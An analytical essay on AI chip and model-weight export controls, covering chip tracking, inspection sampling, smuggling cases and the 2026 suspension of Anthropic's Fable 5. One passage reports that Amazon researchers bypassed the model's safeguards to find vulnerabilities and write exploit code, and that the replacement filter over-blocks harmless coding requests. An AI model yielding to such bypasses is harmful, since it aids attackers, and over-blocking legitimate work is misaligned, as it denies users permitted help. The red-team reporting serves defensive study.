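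In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to accept this monitoring, by enrolling in Fleet Intelligence, if they wanted official partner status and the preferential access to scarce chips that comes with it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026). On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

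The academic proposals expected a government or an international body to impose a condition of this kind. Here the seller has imposed it, and the seller loses revenue if it enforces the condition strictly. Nvidia had not announced a start date or disclosed any penalty for refusing. It plans its own physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and it counts more than 100,000 chips in the system. That count measures how widely operators have installed the software, not whether it would catch a smuggler, who could remove it. The chip would then stop reporting, as it also would if it broke down or the operator switched it off for repairs.

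The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply under the draft: facility inspections, statements by the company, or location signals from the chip. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. If companies can choose freely among the three ways to comply, many will probably submit statements, which are the easiest to falsify.

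The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its November announcement makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

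### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

An inspector doesn't have to find every chip. Suppose a data center should have 10,000 and 5% of them are missing. A chip picked at random has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that all of 60 randomly chosen chips are there is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6%. An inspector who looks for 60 chips will therefore find at least one gap about 95% of the time. In general, the chance of finding a gap is

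P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is the share of chips missing and n the number the inspector checks.

The size of the data center hardly affects the result, so 60 checks would work about as well on the Malaysian company's 4,000 chips. But the result depends heavily on the share of chips missing. If 1% are missing, 60 checks find a gap only 45% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to get back to 95%.

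The formula assumes that the inspector samples from a complete list, with every chip equally likely to be picked. It also assumes that the operator can't replace missing chips after learning which ones the inspector has picked, and that the inspector never mistakes a dummy for a real chip. The Super Micro case casts doubt on the last assumption. If dummies replaced the missing 5% and inspectors recognized only one dummy in ten, the chance of finding a problem would fall from 95% to 26%.

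Chips also tend to disappear together, because a typical H100 server holds eight and a smuggler is likely to take the whole server. Someone who inspects eight servers covers 64 chips but makes only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers are missing, those eight checks will find a missing server about a third of the time.

An inspector who finds every chip in its rack still doesn't know how the chips are being used. A prohibited customer could be using all of them.

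### Who is using them, and is the site secure?

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be running everyday cloud services for an American business, or it might belong to a cluster that a middleman linked to China uses to train models. Its location would be the same in both cases, so tracking it wouldn't identify the customer. That point still holds, although Nvidia's system has since made the article's broader claim, that tracking at scale isn't feasible, less convincing.

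An inspector has to rely on contracts, company registers and payment records to learn who the customers are, and these depend on honest entries. Even who controls the data center can be hard to establish, as with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. It began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, and committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Singapore's police later warned its former chief executive for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but were still investigating the company and six other people in November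 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

The United States is conducting its own criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed diverted chips. It had disclosed no charges by mid-November, and Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Indonesian police who searched the company's local office for the FBI found server racks, apparently still in their packaging, but no AI chips. A senior Indonesian official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026) that investigators believe much of the hardware went on to China, possibly by private jet. The official spoke anonymously, and no court has tested the claim.

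An inspector would need different evidence for each of the two suspicions about Megaspeed. An empty rack would support the suspicion that chips went to China, but not the suspicion that Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies from chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Such rentals were often lawful before November 2026.

A condition that relies on the exporter to investigate its buyer is weakest when the buyer is a large customer, because the exporter then has a reason not to look too closely. The alleged front company in the Super Micro case provided about one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

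Of the claims a firm makes, those about security have the shortest record of being checked. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's yearly assessments, so nobody knows how well the assessors would have done. A chip's cryptographic proof can show that its software is intact, but not who has a key to the server room. To learn facts like these, Scher and Thiergart put considerable weight on interviews and whistleblower programs, which need no new technology. An employee may know that a customer is a front, or that guards let visitors in without recording them.

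### What are the chips computing?

In principle, a data center could show that it had not hosted a forbidden training run by accounting for its chips' time. It would record every job, and the inspector would check that the unexplained hours were too few for a run above the limit. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s working at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. The Malaysian company's 4,000 chips provide about 35 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for more than 98% of that time to rule out a single such run spread over the year.

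The inspector would also need to verify that the register was accurate. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running a sample of the recorded jobs in a separate data center to see whether the results match. Both sides would have to trust that data center not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Inspectors could instead try to detect training from external signs such as power consumption, but a government that wanted to cheat could disguise those signs.

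Belfield suggested a more promising idea for chips sold to less trusted countries, which is to limit how fast they can exchange data. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips answering users' questions mainly send out text. An operator could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but very slowly with everything outside the group. The chips could still answer questions but would be of little use in a big training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing anyone's code. Inspectors would still have to visit to check for added cables.

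Better training methods could undermine several of these checks. If developers learn to train models across many separate sites, inspectors can't ignore small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a cluster of 5,000 chips, close to the size of the Malaysian order, that could contribute to a covert training run.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) still described it as a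 proposal.

Inspectors would then have to check whether the devices used to verify compliance had themselves been compromised. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a randomly chosen one in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, these inspections would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. Tampering with only a handful would probably go unnoticed, and that might be enough to steal a model, though not to train one.

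### How much smuggling is there?

CSET considers it indisputable that chips are reaching unauthorized countries, including China, but says the volume is unknown. American officials say prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations involving billions of dollars of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

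Smuggled AI chips reach Russia as well as China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case alone is slightly more than Nvidia earned from lawful sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026, in Spanish) reports that Nvidia nevertheless said that October that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power China already has.

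$2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price in the smaller smuggling case that Gomes cites. The real number is probably lower because the price of a server includes other parts. But even 40,000 chips would be enough for the kind of training run that BIS wanted to prevent with the Diffusion Rule, so a single smuggling network of this size could matter if most of its chips went to one developer. If dozens of buyers each got a few hundred, Nvidia's description would be more accurate. The published figures don't show how the chips were distributed.

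Detected cases are also a poor guide to the total amount of smuggling. More prosecutions can mean more smuggling or better policing, and the most careful smugglers may not appear in the figures.

### What happens after a certificate is withdrawn?

Suppose BIS discovers in January that the Malaysian company lied about its customers and bars it from future orders. The 4,000 chips the company already has would keep working. Running at half speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations over the next year, roughly three times what it took to train GPT-4.

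The Megaspeed investigation shows how long it can take even to stop new sales. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. If most of the chips had already gone to China, as the Indonesian official alleges, ending sales did not recover them.

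Location checks would speed this up but not solve it. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let the government find diverted chips but not disable them. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the license before connecting. BIS could then stop a cheating company's existing chips, as it could with the expiring licenses in Gomes's plan.

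Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, reports Nvidia's claim that smuggled servers often have short lives because they receive no official support or software updates. This is a mild restriction of the same kind, and buyers have apparently been willing to accept it.

Any way of shutting down chips remotely creates a new target. A hostile government that stole the licensing keys could disable data centers, including American ones, that hospitals or banks depend on. A hidden weakness would be just as dangerous, and buyers have reason to suspect one. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. To address this suspicion, they suggest having rival countries review every design choice together, or develop the parts from scratch. They also warn that commercial chipmakers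 tend to compromise on security testing because they are in a hurry to release products.

The government that controls the licenses might also abuse them, for example to win a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, made by rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly authorize something the other had forbidden. This works less well against a malicious shutdown, because either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor disagree. Gomes's rule that several authorities must agree would help prevent such shutdowns, but it would also let a cheating company's allies protect the company.

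The objections are weaker when the restriction is limited. If a chip's license lasts several months and the chip only slows down when it expires, an attacker has less to exploit than with an instant off switch. The delay gives an honest operator time to appeal, but it also lets a dishonest one keep computing for several more months. Foreign buyers may not accept even this control, particularly if they can buy Chinese chips without it.

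### Who does the inspecting?

Most of these methods eventually require someone to visit a site. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained" and says they make a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 Bloomberg article that reported staff shortages and licensing delays at the agency. Seven months later, BIS increased its workload by requiring licenses for five more countries and setting a limit on remote access.

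BIS also depends on local governments abroad. In June 2025, for example, Singaporean law enforcement officers worked with BIS agents on the Megaspeed visit.

Location checks can direct inspectors to the most suspicious sites, but they also produce false alarms. Suppose a million chips report every week and one in a thousand fails to respond for an innocent reason, such as a repair. BIS would have 1,000 false leads a week and need a quick way to dismiss most of them without a visit.

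More staff wouldn't help if officials were slow to act on what they knew. In November, Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department says the case began with its own monitoring.

Honest companies also have trade secrets to protect. Counting chips reveals little of commercial value, but re-running a customer's training job requires the customer's code and data. Companies therefore have most reason to resist the checks on use that would be most convincing. Location checks are easier to accept because they need no visit and can reveal only a chip's general area. Limits on data transfer don't require access to code either.

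Remote monitoring may give Nvidia hints about what a customer is doing, because the readings that Fleet Intelligence sends it include power use. Honest customers might reveal more than cheats, who would try to disguise their power use. CSET recommends that an outside body certified by BIS run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that operators install, so a data center can at least examine what it sends.

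## Can exports of AI models be made conditional in the same way?

A developer can give foreign users access to an AI model by sending the weights to a foreign company, publishing them for anyone to download, or keeping them on its own servers and letting foreigners use the model over the internet. A government can put conditions on each, but it can reliably withdraw access only if the weights stay on the developer's servers.

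### Sending, publishing and serving

Suppose an American developer wants the Malaysian company to run its newest model on the 4,000 H100s, so that customers in the region get faster answers. The developer would send a copy of the weights, and the US government could make that transfer depend on much the same things as a chip sale, such as who owns the company and whether its security has passed an inspection. If the company later broke its promises, the developer could tell it to delete the weights, but nobody could be sure that it had deleted every copy. The company would lose updates and future models but could keep using the old one.

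If the developer publishes the weights, there is no buyer to certify. The government could set a condition for publication, such as passing tests for dangerous capabilities, but it could no longer withhold the weights once people had downloaded them.

With online access, customers receive only the model's answers. Permission can depend on the customer, the country or the type of use, and the developer can close an account almost at once. But it can't take back the answers, and a customer who collects enough of them can train a rival model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains this technique, known as distillation, and notes that the American developer Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using it.

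It can also be hard to know who is using a model online. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a model without anyone logging in. An approved American customer could therefore give its foreign employees access without intending to.

### The American control on weights

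The Diffusion Rule of January 2025, better known for its limits on chips, also contained the only American attempt at a standing control on model weights, which BIS classified as 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

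Exporters would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, and BIS would have presumed denial outside the United States and its 18 favored allies. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a license exception for companies headquartered in those countries. An American cloud company could therefore have hosted a controlled model in its own Malaysian data center if it met BIS's security conditions. BIS would probably have refused a Malaysian company the same weights, even if its security was equally good.

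BIS explained in the Diffusion Rule's preamble that it allowed hosting abroad because American developers might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well. It put no new limits on online access, which it saw as a way for the rest of the world to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places.

The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on controlled American chips. If the Malaysian company had trained its own model above the threshold, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to another country. Its 4,000 H100s, running at half their peak speed, would have taken about 19 months to do that much training, so the control mattered mainly to much larger operators. Cloud providers had a related duty. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces a red flag that BIS added for providers who helped certain foreign-owned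 customers train a model of this size.

Published weights were exempt, in line with BIS's usual treatment of published information. An American developer could therefore have published its weights worldwide, including in China, without a license. To send the same weights privately to a Swiss bank, it would have needed a license, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

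When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said that the rule had "stifled American innovation," burdened companies and caused tension with trading partners relegated to "second-tier" status, as Swanson reports in *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). These objections were to the rule as a whole, and mostly to its treatment of chips, so they don't show whether BIS thought a narrower control on weights would also be a mistake.

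BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with the provision on weights trained abroad and the license exception, according to Holland & Knight. BIS never enforced the control, so there is no evidence of how well it could have detected an unlicensed transfer. A developer can send weights over the internet without a customs officer seeing them. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China still limits who may receive models trained on those chips.

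### Why the recipient's security matters more

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and leaves the original in place, whereas one who steals 5% of a data center's chips gets only 5% of its computing power, and the owner can notice that the chips are missing. BIS gave this as a reason for its export control on model weights, noting that a thief could instantly send copies anywhere in the world.

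The risk also grows with each company that holds the weights. If a developer sends them to 20 companies, and each independently has a 5% chance of losing them to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If better security cut each company's chance to 1%, the total would fall to about 18%. A single careless recipient of weights can undo the precautions of all the others. A chip exporter can tolerate an occasional bad buyer, because if the same 20 companies held equal numbers of chips and each had a 5% chance of losing them, the average loss would be one company's chips a year.

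A certificate for weights therefore needs to specify which attackers the recipient can resist. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, proposed a scale for this. A developer at Security Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at Level 2 can stop professional hackers making opportunistic attacks. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies.

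RAND designed the levels for AI developers, but a government could require any company that receives weights to meet one of them. If the Malaysian company were certified at Level 3, the developer would have good reason to think the company could protect the weights from a criminal gang or a bribed employee, but not from Chinese intelligence. A government worried mainly about China would need to require Level 4 or 5, which would be extremely hard for a commercial data center to meet.

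The developer's own servers need comparable security. If they are only at Level 2, a foreign intelligence agency can steal the model from them, no matter how strict a certificate the Malaysian company must have.

Monitoring can't make up for weak security as easily with model weights as it can with chips. An inspector who finds chips missing can at least stop the next shipment before the thief has enough for a large cluster. If weights are stolen, there may be nothing left to protect by the time anyone discovers the theft.

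### Who could use the strongest models in 2026

In 2026, companies voluntarily restricted access to some of their strongest models, and the US government also intervened. The most important case involved two models that Anthropic released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who set the limit |
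|---|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic's earlier Mythos model | A handful of organizations | Anthropic |
| 9–12 June | Fable 5 | The general public | Anthropic |
| 9–12 June | Mythos 5 | A few partners working on cyber defense | Anthropic |
| 12–26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off everyone to comply |
| From 26 June | Mythos 5 | Organizations on a government list | The Commerce Department |
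| Late June | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A small set of approved customers | OpenAI, at the US government's request |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 | Users worldwide | Anthropic, after the government lifted its order |

Anthropic's early limits were company policy. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first considered a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards. Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards intended to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information.

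Fable 5's suspension resulted from an export control. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using both models, including its own foreign employees and others living in the United States. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit it. The administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was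 narrow and gave users no capability specific to Mythos.

A ban on foreign users did not suit this problem, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. The eventual remedy was a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and answers for all users, regardless of nationality. Anthropic, which trained it, says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

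The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to a list of organizations and their foreign employees. The list worked somewhat like the one for approved Emirati chip buyers, except that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time.

Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to contribute to standards for later models. DW reports that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic has since begun selling a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, to individuals and businesses.

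These conditions applied to the seller, which can be more practical for online access than certifying each buyer, because one improvement to the model's safeguards covers every customer. But Anthropic agreed to its commitments while its newest products were offline and it had little bargaining power. Chip buyers face the same hold-up problem once they have paid for a certificate.

There was also no agreed standard for how serious a bypass had to be before the government acted. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first measure if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic is drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so a government that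 adopted it would rely on a standard written largely by the industry.

OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 falls somewhere between company policy and a government order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes it as a response to a request. After what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse.

### Is online access an export?

The government's power to issue the June order is doubtful. Sending weights abroad is fairly clearly an export of technology, but customers who use a model online never receive its weights. American rules also cover "deemed exports," in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review argues that answering a user's questions is probably not a release, because BIS has traditionally used the term for transfers of things like source code and has treated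 cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

The government's best reply may be that users can extract some of a model's abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review describes a similar case in ordinary software that weakens this reply. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version.

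Commerce also cited a regulation about military intelligence users from only certain countries, including China and Russia, although its order covered foreigners from all countries. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

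BIS can at least tie its November limit on rented chips to the shipment of a physical product, but nothing is shipped when a foreign user sends a question to a model on an American server. A lasting system of conditions on online access would probably need a new law from Congress.

### Models that anyone can download

A condition on closed models achieves less if a foreign buyer can download something nearly as good. Anthropic says every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for publishing its weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is correct, the order kept foreigners from getting help from Fable 5 that a Chinese model could have given them.

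Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary with the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. That estimate is now more than a year old, and the lag in a particular skill can be longer than the average.

Even a short lag might be useful for the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. If attackers have to wait three months for an open-weight equivalent, defenders with early access can use that time to fix the worst flaws. BIS similarly argued that controlling weights would give people time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. A few months would help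 much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and other defenses usually take longer to prepare.

Controls on online access could also lengthen the lag if they made distillation harder. To do that, developers would have to spot customers who collect large numbers of answers, perhaps through many accounts, which is a different task from checking nationality.

BIS partly accepted the objection about open-weight models when it designed 4E091. The control did not apply to a closed model if someone had published a more powerful one, and BIS measured power by the number of training operations. Suppose a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An American developer could then have exported the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a license, even if better training methods had made it far more capable of cyberattacks than the Chinese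 model. To avoid this, BIS would have had to compare the models by testing what they could do, and repeat the tests whenever someone published a strong new one.

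## Why would a state join such a regime?

A government deciding whether to join an international AI regime can use the same test as a company deciding whether to seek a certificate. Joining has a cost, and it pays off only if members get chips that outsiders don't. A state gains by joining if

(p₁ − p₀) × V > C

where p₁ is its chance of getting chips as a member and p₀ its chance as an outsider. V is the value of access over the state's best alternative, such as buying Chinese chips. C is the cost of joining, which can include paying for a regulator, admitting inspectors and losing customers whom the regime excludes.

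### An illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that a state values access at 100 and the burden of joining at 30. The four cases below use the distinction between a certificate that is necessary for export and one that is sufficient.

| Rule | Member's chance of chips | Outsider's chance | Gain from joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary only, strict exporter | 20% | 0% | 20 | Stay out |
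| Necessary only, lenient exporter | 60% | 0% | 60 | Join |
| Sufficient only | 100% | 80% | 20 | Stay out |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 100 | Join |

The strict exporter sells nothing to outsiders, but it refuses so many members that joining isn't worth the cost. Under the sufficient-only rule, every member gets the exports, but joining still isn't worth the cost because outsiders are nearly as likely to get them. If access is worth 100 and joining costs 30, the state gains from joining under a necessary certificate only if the exporter approves more than 30% of members, and under a sufficient one only if outsiders have less than a 70% chance of approval.

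A government may want well-regulated AI for its own sake, but other countries' precautions protect it whether or not it joins. The proposals therefore add a reward that only participating states receive.

### How far can a member trust the exporter?

Most of the cost of joining comes early, while the chips arrive over many years, so a government has to guess how the exporter will behave later. If the state in the illustration expects the lenient exporter to cut it off halfway through the period, its gain falls from 60 to 30, which is no more than the cost of joining.

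Malaysia's experience gives other governments reason to doubt that cooperating will protect their companies' access to AI chips. In July 2025, Malaysia introduced requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Sixteen months later, the United States still put Malaysia on its list of five countries that need licenses. Nvidia then told server makers not to deliver orders to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, so at least temporarily, Malaysia's cooperation gave its companies no advantage in getting servers.

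Washington could answer that the license requirement was a response to the failure of Malaysia's controls. BIS also considers a country's export controls when it reviews license applications, so the 2025 rules may still help Malaysian buyers. But BIS has not said how much weight it gives these controls, so it is hard for a government to judge whether stricter ones would be worth the expense.

An exporter can also penalize states that stay out. The Commerce Department has said it could blacklist companies and restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion (The Vanguard USA, 2026). In the illustration, a trade penalty worth 15 to the state would make it join even under the strict exporter, because 20 plus 15 exceeds 30. Such a penalty could also persuade a country that doesn't want chips but sells other goods to America. However, a government might sign without intending to enforce the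 rules, which would leave the inspectors with more to do.

### Could the state buy Chinese chips instead?

The illustration sets V at 100, which assumes the state has no alternative. If Chinese chips would give it 50 of that value, V falls to 50, and joining under the lenient exporter is worth only 30, the same as the cost. If the certificate were both necessary and sufficient, the state would still join as long as Chinese chips gave it less than 70.

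Supply seems to have been the tightest limit on Chinese chips so far. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. That estimate is well over a year old, and output has probably grown since. But between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data described in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Not all of those chips were necessarily delivered, but applications on that scale suggest that Chinese suppliers were not meeting demand at home, which would leave few chips for Malaysia or Thailand.

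Chinese developers have also gone abroad for American hardware. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. If a leading Chinese developer rented Nvidia chips abroad, Chinese chips were probably a poor substitute for training at that scale. They may be a better substitute in data centers that only run finished models, which is all that many host countries' customers need.

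The United States has also tried to make the alternative, Chinese chips, legally risky. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, "risks violating" American export rules. Buyers were supposed to confirm with the supplier that all required authorizations were in effect, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A Malaysian data center that planned to mix Huawei and Nvidia chips could therefore endanger its Nvidia supply. This makes access to American chips more valuable, but it also gives China a reason to build up its own exports, which could eventually weaken the scheme.

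### What a government gives up

For countries that host data centers, the biggest drawback of joining may be losing Chinese business. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that Southeast Asia would have about 75% of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger. The bank OCBC estimated that projects with Chinese links make up about 38.4% of Thailand's approved data center capacity, according to a 2026 Thai-language report on Head Topics. The estimate counts a project if its owner or its main customer is Chinese, so it doesn't measure how much computing Chinese companies rent.

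How much of this business a member would lose depends on what the regime tests. BIS's limit on rented computing depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which a Thai data center can't change. A safety regime that China had joined could let the same customer keep renting if the customer held a license. Thailand would therefore probably lose less business by joining an organization like the IAIO than the present dispute with Washington suggests.

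The risk of Chinese retaliation may also discourage states from joining. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that China called the November rule economic coercion and promised to take necessary measures to protect its interests. Its complaint was against Washington, but a government that depends on trade with China has to consider whether China could target it too.

Customer confidentiality is another obstacle to joining. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Star, in a report carried by The Jakarta Post, that Malaysian operators had never had to tell the government who their customers were and that most have confidentiality agreements with them. Some operators have little information to give, because they supply only the building and power to customers who bring their own chips. The analyst recommended a secure, confidential reporting channel so that officials could identify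 the affected sites without exposing commercial information. That would make joining easier, but not for an operator whose customers object to any disclosure.

Singapore has found a way to accept foreign checks without appearing to give up authority. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that his government could help American officials check how local companies use chips, although it does not enforce other countries' export controls. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that he said Singapore already tracks how data centers there deploy these chips. A government might find an inspector from an international body easier to defend at home than one from Washington, even if both ask for the same records.

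### Chipmakers, hosts and everyone else

Access to chips is a weak reward for the countries that make them. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would join mainly to control where chips go, or to keep buying one another's parts and machines. The main drawbacks for them are lost sales and less freedom to refuse buyers. Countries with leading AI companies also have secrets to protect. Trager and colleagues note that less advanced states may use international institutions to learn about others' technology, as states are believed to have done through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

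China makes chips too, but it can't buy the best foreign ones, so it would gain a great deal from a regime that admitted it and guaranteed access to them. But American policy has weakened China's reason to join by letting Chinese companies get some chips through individual licenses. The 900,000 approved chips improved China's prospects outside the regime. A buyer that wants only that class of chip may see no reason to join, although one that wants the newest chips still would.

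The prospect of access should work best as an incentive for host countries, which want chips, can't make them, and compete with neighbors for the same investors. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

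The short-term loss from restricted access may be smaller than those figures suggest. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports CIMB Bank's worst-case estimate that the November rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That estimate assumes that data center operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of construction is postponed. The government might reasonably care more about its reputation with investors, which could take longer to recover. Shares in two Malaysian companies involved in data center expansion fell by nearly 20% the day after Washington announced the rule.

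Singapore has less at stake than its trade figures suggest. According to 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but buyers there used only about 1% of the chips. Wong said he could manage a loss of transshipment and was more concerned about chips for local companies. A regime that threatened only Singapore's role as a trading center would therefore have less influence over Singapore than one that threatened its own data centers.

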